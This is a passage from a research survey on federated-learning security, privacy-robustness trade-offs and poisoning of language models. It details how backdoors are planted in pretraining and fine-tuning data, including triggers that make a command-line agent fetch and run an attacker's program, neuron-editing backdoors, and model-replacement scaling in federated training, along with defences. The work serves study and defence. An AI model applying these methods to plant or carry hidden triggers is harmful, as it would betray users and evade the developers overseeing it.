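Suppose client C tries to distort the sum by pretending to hold 50 instead of 7. Its masked message looks as random as an honest one, so the server can't detect the lie. The server can't compute a median or a trimmed mean either, because it has no individual values to compare. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) note in *RoFL* that computing such rules on hidden updates would require general-purpose secure computation, which has too much overhead to be practical.

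They instead have every client prove that its hidden update is small. The client first sends a commitment to each parameter, which fixes the value without revealing it. It then sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the server that a statement about the committed values is true and reveals nothing else. In the example, the clients could prove that their values lie between 0 and 10. C could still lie, but it couldn't add more than 3 to the true sum.

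RoFL can limit either each parameter or the length of the whole update. To prove a limit on length, the client also commits to the square of each parameter, proves that the squares are correct, and proves that they add up to less than the square of the limit. The client still has to prove that each parameter is within a range, because the arithmetic wraps around and the square of an enormous number could otherwise come out small.

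These proofs require a lot of computation and bandwidth. For an update with 262,000 parameters, Lycklama and colleagues measured about 155 seconds of computation on a strong client machine and about 500 seconds on a weak one. The client uploaded 51 to 75 megabytes, 48 to 72 times the size of the plain update, and the server spent 19 to 20 seconds checking each client. Computation time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model with a billion parameters would take even the strong machine nearly a week per round.

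Spot checks save computing time. The server waits until the client has committed to its update, then picks random parameters to check. If an attack needs at least 0.5% of the parameters to exceed the limit, checking about 3,700 random parameters misses it less than once in 100 million attempts. This cut the strong machine's time from 154 seconds to 9. Spot checks don't work for limits on length, because a single enormous parameter can make the sum of squares wrap around. *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023) checks length approximately instead. An update up to 1.2 times the limit will probably pass, but one at 1.4 times the limit or more will almost certainly fail.

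A cheating client can also block training indefinitely by failing the check, because RoFL's server has to abandon the round when it detects a cheat. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) removes the cheat's contribution and finishes the sum in three exchanges of messages, where an earlier protocol with the same guarantee typically needs 9 to 13. Fewer exchanges matter because slow phones drop out at every one. A client took about half a second to prove it had kept within the limits for 1,000 parameters and 8 seconds for 16,000, plus another 0.5 to 7 seconds for Armadillo's other proofs. Ma and colleagues treat large language models as out of scope.

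Even a perfect proof shows only that an update is small. The server still averages the updates, so f attackers among n clients can shift the average by up to 2fB/n in every round, where B is the limit on an update's length. Lycklama and colleagues found that such limits do little against backdoors aimed at rare kinds of input. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) instead has the server read every update, apply a robust rule and prove to everyone else that it did so correctly. The clients get robust aggregation but no privacy from the server.

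### The price of having both

Differential privacy and robustness conflict even without encryption, because the noise gives attackers more room to hide. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, calculated the cost for record-level privacy when the server is honest but curious, so each client must add its own noise. Suppose n clients hold m records each, f of the clients are Byzantine, and the model has d parameters. Ignoring logarithms, the error is at least of the order of

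d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n)·1/(ε²m²) + (f/n)·G².

- d/(ε²nm²) is the cost of privacy alone. It rises with the number of parameters, because each one needs noise.
- (f/n)·G² is the limit that heterogeneity imposes even without privacy.
- (f/n)·1/(ε²m²) is the extra cost of requiring privacy and robustness together.

The extra error is d/f times smaller than the error from privacy alone, so it is negligible by comparison for a network with millions of parameters. For losses with a single well-defined minimum, Allouah and colleagues reach the bound by finding the n − f updates that agree most closely and averaging them, but with 10 Byzantine clients among 100, the server would have to examine about 17 trillion groups. The lower bound assumes a very small ε, below about 0.024 for eight hospitals with 1,000 records each.

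Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, proved a corresponding result for participant-level privacy. Their definition protects honest clients only, and it must hold whatever the Byzantine clients send. The squared gradient error is at least of the order of

(f/n)·G² + (1 + f/n)·dG²·log(1/δ)/(ε²(n − f)²).

The term (f/n)·G² is again the limit without privacy. If no clients lie, the rest reduces to dG²·log(1/δ)/(ε²n²), the error due to privacy alone. This term falls with the square of the number of clients, because each client contributes a smaller share of the result and needs less noise to hide it. It also depends on G², because identical clients would have nothing to hide from one another. It doesn't depend on the number of records per client, because in the worst case all of a client's records are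 identical and extra ones add no information.

If f of the n clients are Byzantine, the error that privacy adds is multiplied by 1 + f/n. This factor is always less than 1.5 because f is below n/2, and the theorem ignores constant factors. Requiring both privacy and robustness to Byzantine clients therefore adds little more error than the sum of what each adds alone.

The number of clients matters far more. For a model with a million parameters, ε = 0.5, δ = 10⁻⁷ and 1% of clients Byzantine, leaving out constants, privacy adds about 0.66G² to the error with 10,000 clients and 0.00007G² with a million. The Byzantine clients add 0.01G² in both cases.

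The proof of the joint limit uses two attacks that the server can't tell apart. Suppose two of ten clients hold data with the value +4, two hold −4 and six hold 0. If the clients with −4 are lying, the honest average is +1. If the clients with +4 are lying, it is −1. As in the proof of the limit without privacy, the liars imitate honest clients, so both attacks produce the same messages as a case in which nobody lies. The server must therefore give the same answer in all three cases, and that answer will be off by at least 1 in one of the two attacks. Xiang and colleagues then construct datasets whose averages lie between the two honest averages. A private algorithm that did well in both attacks could estimate those averages more accurately than a known limit on private averaging allows.

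Their matching algorithm, ByzULDP, relies on a trusted server that sees every update. The algorithm guards against other clients and outsiders who examine the model. Xiang and colleagues argue that trusting the server is realistic in healthcare and finance, where its operator is legally accountable. This design also avoids the conflict with secure aggregation, but it gives no protection if the operator is curious or an intruder takes over the server.

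In each round of ByzULDP, a client clips its gradient and sends a running average of its recent gradients. The server blends each client's message with the noisy result it published in the previous round, takes the trimmed mean, adds noise and updates the model. Blending reduces the noise needed to hide a client's contribution. If the old result makes up 90% of the blend, a client can move the new one by only a tenth as much as it could without blending, so a tenth of the noise is enough. Without blending, the proven bound on the error grows without limit as training continues.

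ByzULDP matches the lower bound only when the loss has a single well-defined minimum and the clipping length is of the same order as G, and even then only up to a factor that depends on the shape of the loss. For neural networks, whose losses have many minima, a gap remains. The best possible error is also unknown when clients can't trust the server. An earlier method for that case has a proven joint error term about n times larger than ByzULDP's.

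Both Xiang's and Allouah's analyses assume that no gradient exceeds a fixed length. Islamov and colleagues point out that this assumption fails even for a simple quadratic loss. They prove guarantees without it for an algorithm that uses local noise and tolerates Byzantine clients, though they tested the algorithm only on small networks that recognise handwritten digits.

### Private training in use

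*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start, with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. At its release, it was the largest open model trained this way. Each training step averaged gradients from about 518,000 passages, because larger batches reduce the effect of the noise added for privacy.

The model is much less capable than non-private models of its size. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it answered 11% of questions correctly, while Google's non-private Gemma 3 with a billion parameters answered 40% and GPT-2, released in 2019, answered 6%. Its developers judge it comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. When they gave it the openings of roughly a million passages from its training data, it never reproduced a continuation, even approximately, whereas all the non-private Gemma models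 they tested sometimes did.

Developers can save computing power by first training a model without differential privacy, then using it only when they fine-tune the model on sensitive data. This protects the fine-tuning data but not the data the model memorised earlier. *LLM-CEG* (2026) tested fine-tuning with ε at 0.5, 2 and 8 and found little difference in how well membership inference worked.

Official statistics have used a much larger ε. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) gives the 2020 US census's reported guarantee as ε = 19.61 with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Taken alone, this guarantee allows one person's data to make an output more than 300 million times as likely. The paper notes that an organisation can report a smaller ε for the same algorithm by choosing a larger δ.

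Comparing these numbers also requires knowing what each guarantee protects. The experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) wanted organisations to report this unit of privacy alongside ε. VaultGemma's unit is a passage of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), not a person or a document. The training data could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. For a passage that appears seven times, the general rule for groups of records guarantees only ε = 14, which puts no useful limit on membership inference.

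## Experiments with poisoned training data

In principle, differential privacy also limits the effect of poisoning, but only when few records are poisoned. For 250 planted passages, VaultGemma's ε of 2 becomes 500, which is too weak a bound to rule out any attack. Models trained without differential privacy have no such guarantee, so researchers have to measure how much poison it takes to corrupt one. They train a model on data they have poisoned and record how often the attack works.

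### How a model learns a backdoor

A language model learns in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. In post-training, it learns from a much smaller, more carefully chosen collection to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

To plant a backdoor in pretraining, an attacker publishes documents in which a trigger, such as a string of characters that rarely occurs elsewhere, comes just before the unwanted behaviour. Each training step on one of these documents makes the model more likely to produce the behaviour after the trigger. Ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to undo this. They also teach the model how to continue text without the trigger, which is why a backdoored model usually seems normal.

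Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the share of the training data that the attacker controls. If a backdoor needs a fixed share, larger training sets are safer because the attacker has to write more. For example, a model with 13 billion parameters would be trained on 260 billion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. Poisoning 0.1% of that data would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. This argument assumes that clean text weakens the effect of poisoned text. If clean text rarely contradicts the backdoor, the number of poisoned documents should matter more than their share.

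### A near-constant number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the argument by training 72 models from scratch, each with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data. If the attack works, the model writes normally until the trigger appears and then produces gibberish.

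The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a model with 600 million parameters but only 0.00016% for one with 13 billion, which trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

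A second experiment used a different behaviour, switching from English to German. Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a point halfway through its original run. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%, and again success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had been trained on. Packing many of them into the same training batch made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that the attack requires a certain number of separate training steps that include poison.

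These results refute the fixed-share argument for simple backdoors, but 250 isn't a universal threshold. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviour they trigger as low-stakes. The number also depends on how the developer trains the model. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo to switch to German, 20 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% at the largest step size they tried, but they needed 90 examples at a step size 16 times smaller.

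### Surviving later training

Most people use models that have been through post-training, so a useful backdoor has to survive it. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then gave the models clean post-training in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, also called instruction tuning, a model imitates example answers. In direct preference optimisation, it learns to favour the better of two answers. The researchers tried four attacks:

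- **Gibberish.** After post-training, the trigger still produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts.
- **Prompt stealing.** The trigger makes the model repeat the text it received, which may be confidential. Poisoned models with more than a billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack.
- **Changed beliefs.** With no trigger at all, poisoned models favoured a chosen product or a false fact more often than clean models did.
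- **Jailbreaking.** The trigger should have made the model comply with harmful requests, but the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones.

Zhang and colleagues found that the jailbreak failed because the models had never learned to answer harmful requests coherently from so little poisoned text, not because post-training had removed the behaviour. With the trigger present, the models' output often degenerated. Teaching a model a complicated behaviour may therefore take far more poisoned text than teaching it to produce gibberish.

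The gibberish attack survived post-training even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned (one million tokens out of 100 billion), but it was not clearly effective at 100,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues' results fall between these figures. Their attack failed with 100 documents (about 168,000 tokens) and worked with 250 (about 420,000). Zhang and colleagues found that model size had no clear effect except on prompt stealing, which worked better on larger models.

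### A backdoor that runs commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a much more dangerous behaviour. They trained command-line agents, language models whose output a computer runs as commands. The backdoor makes an agent download a program from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so one backdoor can serve many purposes.

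The models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. A language model wrote the poison, about half a million documents on thousands of technical topics and in dozens of styles, such as forum answers and manual pages. The attacker in this threat model can only add text to the pretraining data. Post-training used only clean data: supervised fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples, preference training on about 9,400 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks that a program could check.

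Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poisoned text. Demonstrations imitate a chat in which a user mentions the trigger and the assistant replies with the malicious command. Declarations state in ordinary prose that the command belongs with the trigger, as if documenting how a system works. Declarations look less suspicious but worked much better. In a model with 4 billion parameters, using the more effective trigger, they succeeded on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 3.2% for demonstrations. This may be because clean post-training replaces a habit of response but doesn't correct something the model has learned as a fact.

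The researchers also compared a rare trigger with an ordinary one. The rare trigger was a string of ten unusual punctuation marks. An attacker has to place this string where the agent will read it. The ordinary trigger was any file path containing the name "anthropic", so a user at the targeted company could set it off with a normal request.

The agent made 32 attempts at each of about 1,000 prompts. The table shows the results for declarations after all post-training, averaged over three training runs, with the lowest and highest run results in brackets.

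| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, at least one success in 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, single try | Rare trigger, at least one success in 32 tries | Rare trigger, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% |

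Counting an attack as successful if any of 32 tries works makes sense for an attacker who can wait for many users to meet the trigger. A single user of the largest model would have had about an even chance of running the attacker's program. Success rose with model size for both triggers. However, results varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random starting point, and the ranges for the two smaller models overlap.

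Whether the rare trigger activates the backdoor depends heavily on what the user is asking for. If each try had an independent 1.8% chance of success, 44% of prompts would produce at least one success in 32 tries, but only 10.5% did.

Hu and colleagues tested the ordinary trigger on requests to set up software, some of which mention a remote setup script, so downloading and running a program is a natural response. They tested the rare trigger on unrelated tasks and deliberately left out requests to download or install anything. The ordinary trigger's success rate may be higher partly because its prompts were easier.

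Clean models never issued the malicious command, with or without a trigger, so the poison caused the behaviour. Poisoned models never issued the command on a standard set of 300 command-line requests, and issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts on the rare-trigger tasks with the trigger removed. Neither control used setup requests with another company's name in the path, so it's unclear how closely the backdoor was tied to the name "anthropic".

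Post-training hardly weakened the ordinary trigger. In the 4-billion-parameter model, it worked on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The backdoor was less visible before supervised fine-tuning, when the trigger's success rate averaged only 30.2% because the model hadn't yet learned the chat format in which agents receive requests.

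Hu and colleagues also trained models with less poison, but only once at each level and only with the rare trigger. The rate of at least one success in 32 tries fell from 20.0% with the full dose to 0.8% with a tenth of it, and was 1.4% with 2,500 documents. The slight rise is probably noise. A few thousand documents can thus create a dangerous backdoor that occasionally works, but these results don't show that 250 would create a reliable one. They did not test how much poison the ordinary trigger requires.

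### When instruction tuning removes the poison

In a training experiment with smaller models, size had the opposite effect after post-training. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted a preference for one brand over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. The preference had no trigger. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and then gave them clean instruction tuning. They scored each model by checking which of two answers it gave a higher probability, where the answers differed only in the brand they favoured. Clean models favoured the attacker's brand between 51% and 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points 0.1% poison added to that rate.

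| Parameters | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning | Share of effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Models of all sizes learned the preference almost equally strongly, but the larger ones kept much less of it. Each score is based on only 20 test questions for each of three brand pairs, so the difference between the two largest models could easily be due to chance. The poison in this table looked like a chat between a user and an assistant. When Graf and colleagues removed the speaker labels, which would make the text harder to filter, the largest model kept none of the effect.

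The way Hu and colleagues counted successes doesn't explain the disagreement, because their single-try rates also rise with model size. The amount of poison doesn't explain it either. Graf and colleagues trained larger models on more text and kept the share of poison fixed, so the models that retained least had seen the most poison.

The lack of a trigger probably matters. Chat examples in instruction tuning can change how a model answers any question about brands, but clean examples are unlikely to pair a particular file path with a different command. The lack of a trigger can't be the whole explanation, though, because Zhang and colleagues planted preferences without one and still found them after post-training in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

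The experiments also differed in how varied the poisoned data was. Graf and colleagues used only 40 short questions and answers for each preference, so their largest model saw each question and answer thousands of times. Hu and colleagues used half a million documents that stated the same rule in different settings. This variety may help a model learn a rule that still applies when the format changes, instead of the particular sentences it would learn from repetition. The brand texts also resemble demonstrations, which worked poorly in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

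Both trends could arise because larger models learn more from a given number of examples, whether clean or poisoned. A larger model may therefore unlearn a planted behaviour more thoroughly if post-training covers it, but retain the behaviour if post-training doesn't. To test this, researchers would have to plant both a preference and a triggered command in the same models and give them identical post-training, which neither group did.

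### Poisoning after pretraining

An attacker who can reach the post-training data needs far fewer examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. They fitted a formula to the results:

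success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the number of training examples and β the number of poisoned ones. By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000 and about 34 out of 100,000. Other formulas would fit the same data, so it is only a rough guide beyond the sizes tested.

Zhang and colleagues failed to plant this kind of backdoor during pretraining. Here, Llama could already answer questions coherently, so it only had to learn from the poisoned data when to stop refusing.

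Attackers can also poison preference data. Developers show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. A dishonest labeller could always choose the harmful answer when the request contains a trigger. Souly and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which such attacks worked against both direct preference optimisation and the reward model, a separate model that learns to score answers. But those experiments didn't vary the mixture of clean and poisoned data, so it isn't known whether a near-constant number of poisoned examples is also enough for attacks on preference data.

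Researchers also disagree about how easily an attacker could reach this data. Zhang and colleagues consider attacks on post-training less practical because companies often check and curate these datasets by hand. Souly and colleagues point out that the data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate.

Developers who build on other people's datasets or models face a more direct risk. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft study of coding agents, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) can make an agent run an attacker's code. In another Microsoft project, Lazarus, researchers put a backdoor in a capable agent by editing fewer than ten of its neurons, the small units that make up a neural network (Microsoft, *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons*, 2026). The altered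 agent runs the attacker's command when the trigger appears. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that the technique requires no retraining. An attacker therefore needs access to the finished model but not to its training data.

### Finding and removing backdoors

Ordinary tests of ability don't reveal these backdoors. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean model scored 58.3%. On command-line tasks after post-training, the poisoned models chose the right first word of the command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model. Souly and colleagues compared a poisoned Pythia model with a clean one on eight benchmarks, and no score differed by more than a percentage point.

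A tester could instead try to guess the trigger, but a close guess may not work. One of Souly and colleagues' poisoned Llama models complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the real trigger, but only 7% of those that contained similar-looking phrases.

Scanning inputs for strange text doesn't solve the problem either. Real inputs contain a lot of harmless strange text, which causes false alarms, and a scanner would miss a trigger that is an ordinary file path.

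Inspecting a model's parameters has had some success in finding backdoors. Microsoft found that advanced AI agents could identify the unusual edits in Lazarus models. The coding agent Claude Code caught most of the backdoors, according to the Korean news report *MS, 휴면 뉴런 10개 미만 조작해 AI를 잠복 에이전트로…클로드 코드가 대부분 찾았다* (송, 2026). But edits to a handful of neurons may be easier to spot than changes that ordinary training spreads across a whole network. Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectable backdoors show that inspection can't work in every case.

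Developers can also try to remove a backdoor without finding it, by training the model further on clean data. The results vary widely.

| Backdoor | Later training | Success rate afterwards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo switches to German | At least 100 examples of German questions answered in English | Below 30% | Souly and colleagues |
| Pythia switches to German | 2,000 examples of the same kind | Near 0% | Souly and colleagues |
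| Llama 3.1 complies with harmful requests | 100,000 harmless examples | Near 0% | Souly and colleagues |
| Models produce gibberish | Supervised fine-tuning and preference training | Up to 100% | Zhang and colleagues |
| 4-billion-parameter agent runs a malicious command, ordinary trigger | Supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning | 92.7% in at least one of 32 tries | Hu and colleagues |

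Relatively few examples removed the German backdoors because those examples taught the opposite behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't choose examples that teach the opposite. The harmless examples given to Llama removed its backdoor without targeting it, but all the poisoned data had come at the start of fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues spread the poisoned data evenly through the clean data, the backdoor survived.

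Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, for example by asking a person to confirm risky ones or limiting what the agent can access. This would work whatever the trigger is, but they didn't test it.

### What these experiments leave out

Souly and colleagues' largest model had 13 billion parameters and Hu and colleagues' had 4 billion, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Hu and colleagues expect those larger models to be at least as vulnerable, since success was still rising at the largest size they tested. Graf and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that this holds for every kind of poison. The behaviours tested were also simple to describe: producing gibberish, switching language, preferring a brand or issuing one fixed command. A backdoor that made a coding agent insert a different subtle flaw into each program might need much more poison,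 or might not survive post-training.

Commercial developers also keep their data and training methods private. Many now add a stage between pretraining and post-training that gives high-quality text more weight, and Hu and colleagues say its effect on poisoning is unknown. The post-training in their experiments imitates a published recipe on a small scale, so a company's much longer process could remove more of a backdoor or leave just as much of it in place.

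In all four pretraining experiments, the researchers put the poison directly into the training set, so the success rates here apply only once the poison is in the data. A real attacker first has to get it past web crawlers and filters. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance of that separately from their training experiment.

Only the companies that train the largest models can measure these effects at full scale. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these companies plant harmless backdoors in their own pretraining data, at several doses, and check which ones still work in the finished model.

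## Experiments with malicious members of a joint training effort

An attacker in a federation can join as a client, or take over an existing one, and send the server any update it chooses, so it doesn't need to get poisoned text past crawlers and filters. Researchers have simulated such attacks for years, but they disagree about how well the results apply to real federations.

### Model replacement

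Blanchard and colleagues' proof that one client can dictate an average assumes that the client knows everyone else's update. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed that an attacker can come close without knowing them. Their attack, model replacement, works like this:

1. The attacker waits until training has nearly finished. Honest clients then have little left to correct, so their updates roughly cancel out.
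2. It downloads the current model G and trains it on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples. The result is a model X that handles both.
3. It multiplies the difference X − G by a scaling factor γ and sends the product as its update.
4. The server's averaging shrinks the update by the same factor, so the new shared model is almost exactly X.

The server in these experiments computes

new model = G + (η/n) · (sum of the updates),

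where n is the number of clients in the federation and η is the server's step size. The attacker therefore needs γ = n/η. With 100 clients and η = 1, γ is 100. Suppose a parameter stands at 2.0 and the attacker wants 2.5. It sends 100 × 0.5 = 50. If the nine honest clients in that round send updates that add up to 0.3, the parameter becomes 2.0 + 50.3/100 = 2.503. An attacker who doesn't know n or η can raise γ from round to round and check how well the backdoor works.

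Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested a backdoor attack on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of which trained in each round. The backdoor made the model classify certain cars as birds, such as green cars or cars in front of striped walls. A single attacker who scaled up its update in one round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without reducing ordinary accuracy. Training on the same poisoned images without scaling up the update failed. After the successful attack, the backdoor faded as honest clients continued training. It faded faster for green cars than for striped walls, perhaps because the green cars looked more like the honest clients' photos. In a second test, where the model predicted the next word, 8 attackers among about 80,000 clients achieved an average success rate of 50%. Data poisoning alone needed at least 50 times as many attackers to match that rate.

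Secure aggregation helps this attacker, because the server can't see that one update is a hundred times too large.

### Limiting the size of updates

The simplest defence is for the server to clip updates, shortening any that is longer than a limit M.

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested clipping on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, each acting as a client. The backdoor made the model read certain writers' 7s as 1s. The attacker knew M, the limit on the length of an update. During training, it repeatedly pulled its model back to within M/30 of the current shared model, then multiplied the difference by 30, the number of clients per round, so the update never exceeded M. With one attacker in every round, a limit of 5 didn't stop the backdoor, but a limit of 3 did, with almost no loss of accuracy. Most honest updates were shorter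 than 2. Adding a little random noise made the limit of 5 work too.

Sun and colleagues do not say how to choose M, and in later experiments some limits failed to stop backdoors. *FTA* (2023), which introduces a backdoor attack that needs only small updates, reports that clipping undermined earlier attacks on three image datasets but failed on a fourth. Honest updates on that dataset were up to four times as long, so the limit had to be set too high to restrain the attackers. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments still worked 60% to 70% of the time with a limit of 10.

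Attackers can also choose backdoors that need only a small change to the model. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) used inputs that few honest clients have, so there was little training data to correct the error. In one example, the model learned to classify photos of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. With 0.5% to 1% of clients malicious, these backdoors got past clipping, clipping with noise, and Krum. Krum can even help the attacker, because it adopts one client's whole update instead of diluting it by averaging it with others. Wang and colleagues also found that attempts to filter out the attackers removed honest clients with unusual data.

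Attackers can similarly exploit rare words in language models by changing only the parameters that represent those words. In *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022), such backdoors ended up nearly as successful with clipping as without it.

### How many clients an attacker could control

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that most research on untargeted attacks, which lower a model's accuracy on everything, assumes impossibly powerful attackers. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which uses federated learning in its phone keyboard. They compared the usual assumptions with what they consider realistic:

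| | Earlier studies | Realistic range |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 50 to 100 | 1,000 to 10 billion devices, or 2 to 100 organisations |
| Clients per round | All | A small fraction of devices, or all organisations |
| Share compromised | 20% to 50% | Up to 0.1% if the attacker can only poison data, up to 0.01% if it controls updates |

Google's keyboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the clients would control 250 million phones. Even 0.01% would be 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at the $25 per phone that Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate. The attacker would also have to avoid detection and keep up with changes to the app. The researchers argue that someone with that much access could make more money by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud.

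They then tested attacks with these shares of malicious clients, including new attacks stronger than earlier ones. Against plain averaging, attackers who controlled the updates from 0.01% of clients cut accuracy from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 76.4% on a set of shopping records. With clipping, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most tests, even with 1% of clients compromised. More elaborate rules for combining updates did no better. One reason the attacks had so little effect is that the server picks few devices each round. If it picks 50 and 0.01% of all devices are malicious, an attacker takes part in only about one round in 200.

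The nine-point loss on shopping records shows that plain averaging isn't safe even at these shares. The case for clipping is stronger, but it depends on shares that Shejwalkar and colleagues took from surveys and discussions with experts, not from counts of compromised phones. *BadSampler* (2024) presents a newer untargeted attack designed for the same realistic settings.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also didn't test backdoors, which is a larger gap. An untargeted attacker has to keep undoing the work of honest clients, while model replacement can insert a backdoor in one round. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used 8 attackers among 80,000 clients, or 0.01%, which is within the realistic range, but their server didn't clip updates. The rare-input backdoors got past clipping, but with 50 to 100 times that share of attackers. Neither result shows what happens when the server clips updates and only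 0.01% of clients are malicious.

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) supports part of each side's case. It tested backdoors with attackers who join only some rounds and with clients that differ in their data, devices and connections. Many attacks that looked strong in idealised simulations became unstable or damaged the model's ordinary accuracy, which could expose them. But some still worked well with little loss of accuracy, including a rare-input attack on hospital records. Unrealistic tests remain common. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) assumes that 10% to 25% of clients are compromised, and *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark, acknowledges that its settings may not match real deployments.

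The proportion of malicious participants is very different for hospitals, where one malicious member among eight makes up 12.5% of the federation. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider this threat impractical because organisations sign contracts, maintain their software professionally and risk prosecution. Their simulations can't test this judgement about how likely an attack is. They also point out that a company could profit by slightly lowering the accuracy of a competitor's service, and members of a federation can be competitors.

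### Can a filter separate good updates from bad ones?

Raynal and Troncoso (2024), in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, argue that the usual filters can't work, however few clients are malicious. They divide these filters into two types. Distance rules, such as clipping and Krum, judge an update by how far it is from a reference point. Behaviour rules try the update on test examples and reject it if the model gets worse. The argument against distance rules has four steps:

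1. A harmful update can be as close to the reference point as a helpful one.
2. A distance rule therefore filters perfectly only if someone picks a reference point and a threshold that put every harmless update inside and every harmful one outside.
3. Anyone who knew enough to do that could find good updates alone, by searching inside the threshold, and would have nothing to learn from others.
4. So anyone who benefits from joining must accept some harmful updates. These add up over the rounds until the attacker has the model it wants.

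Behaviour rules can reveal every harmful update only if their test examples represent all the inputs the model will receive, and anyone who has such examples could train a good model alone. Hospitals that treat only adults, for example, could learn a lot from a children's hospital, but they have no children's scans to test its updates on.

The claim that harmful updates can look ordinary is well supported by the rare-input backdoors and the attackers who copy the majority in the theory of robust aggregation. The claim that a perfect filter makes collaboration pointless is weaker. A filter can judge an update by comparing it with other clients' updates, as Krum does, so a client may be able to filter well only because it collaborates. Recognising a good update is also easier than searching for one across millions of parameters, and Raynal and Troncoso acknowledge that the search in their proof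 is inefficient.

A federation may not need a perfect filter. Under Allouah and colleagues' guarantee, honest clients with identical gradients can still learn from one another even if they accept some harmful updates from a minority, though those updates could introduce a backdoor.

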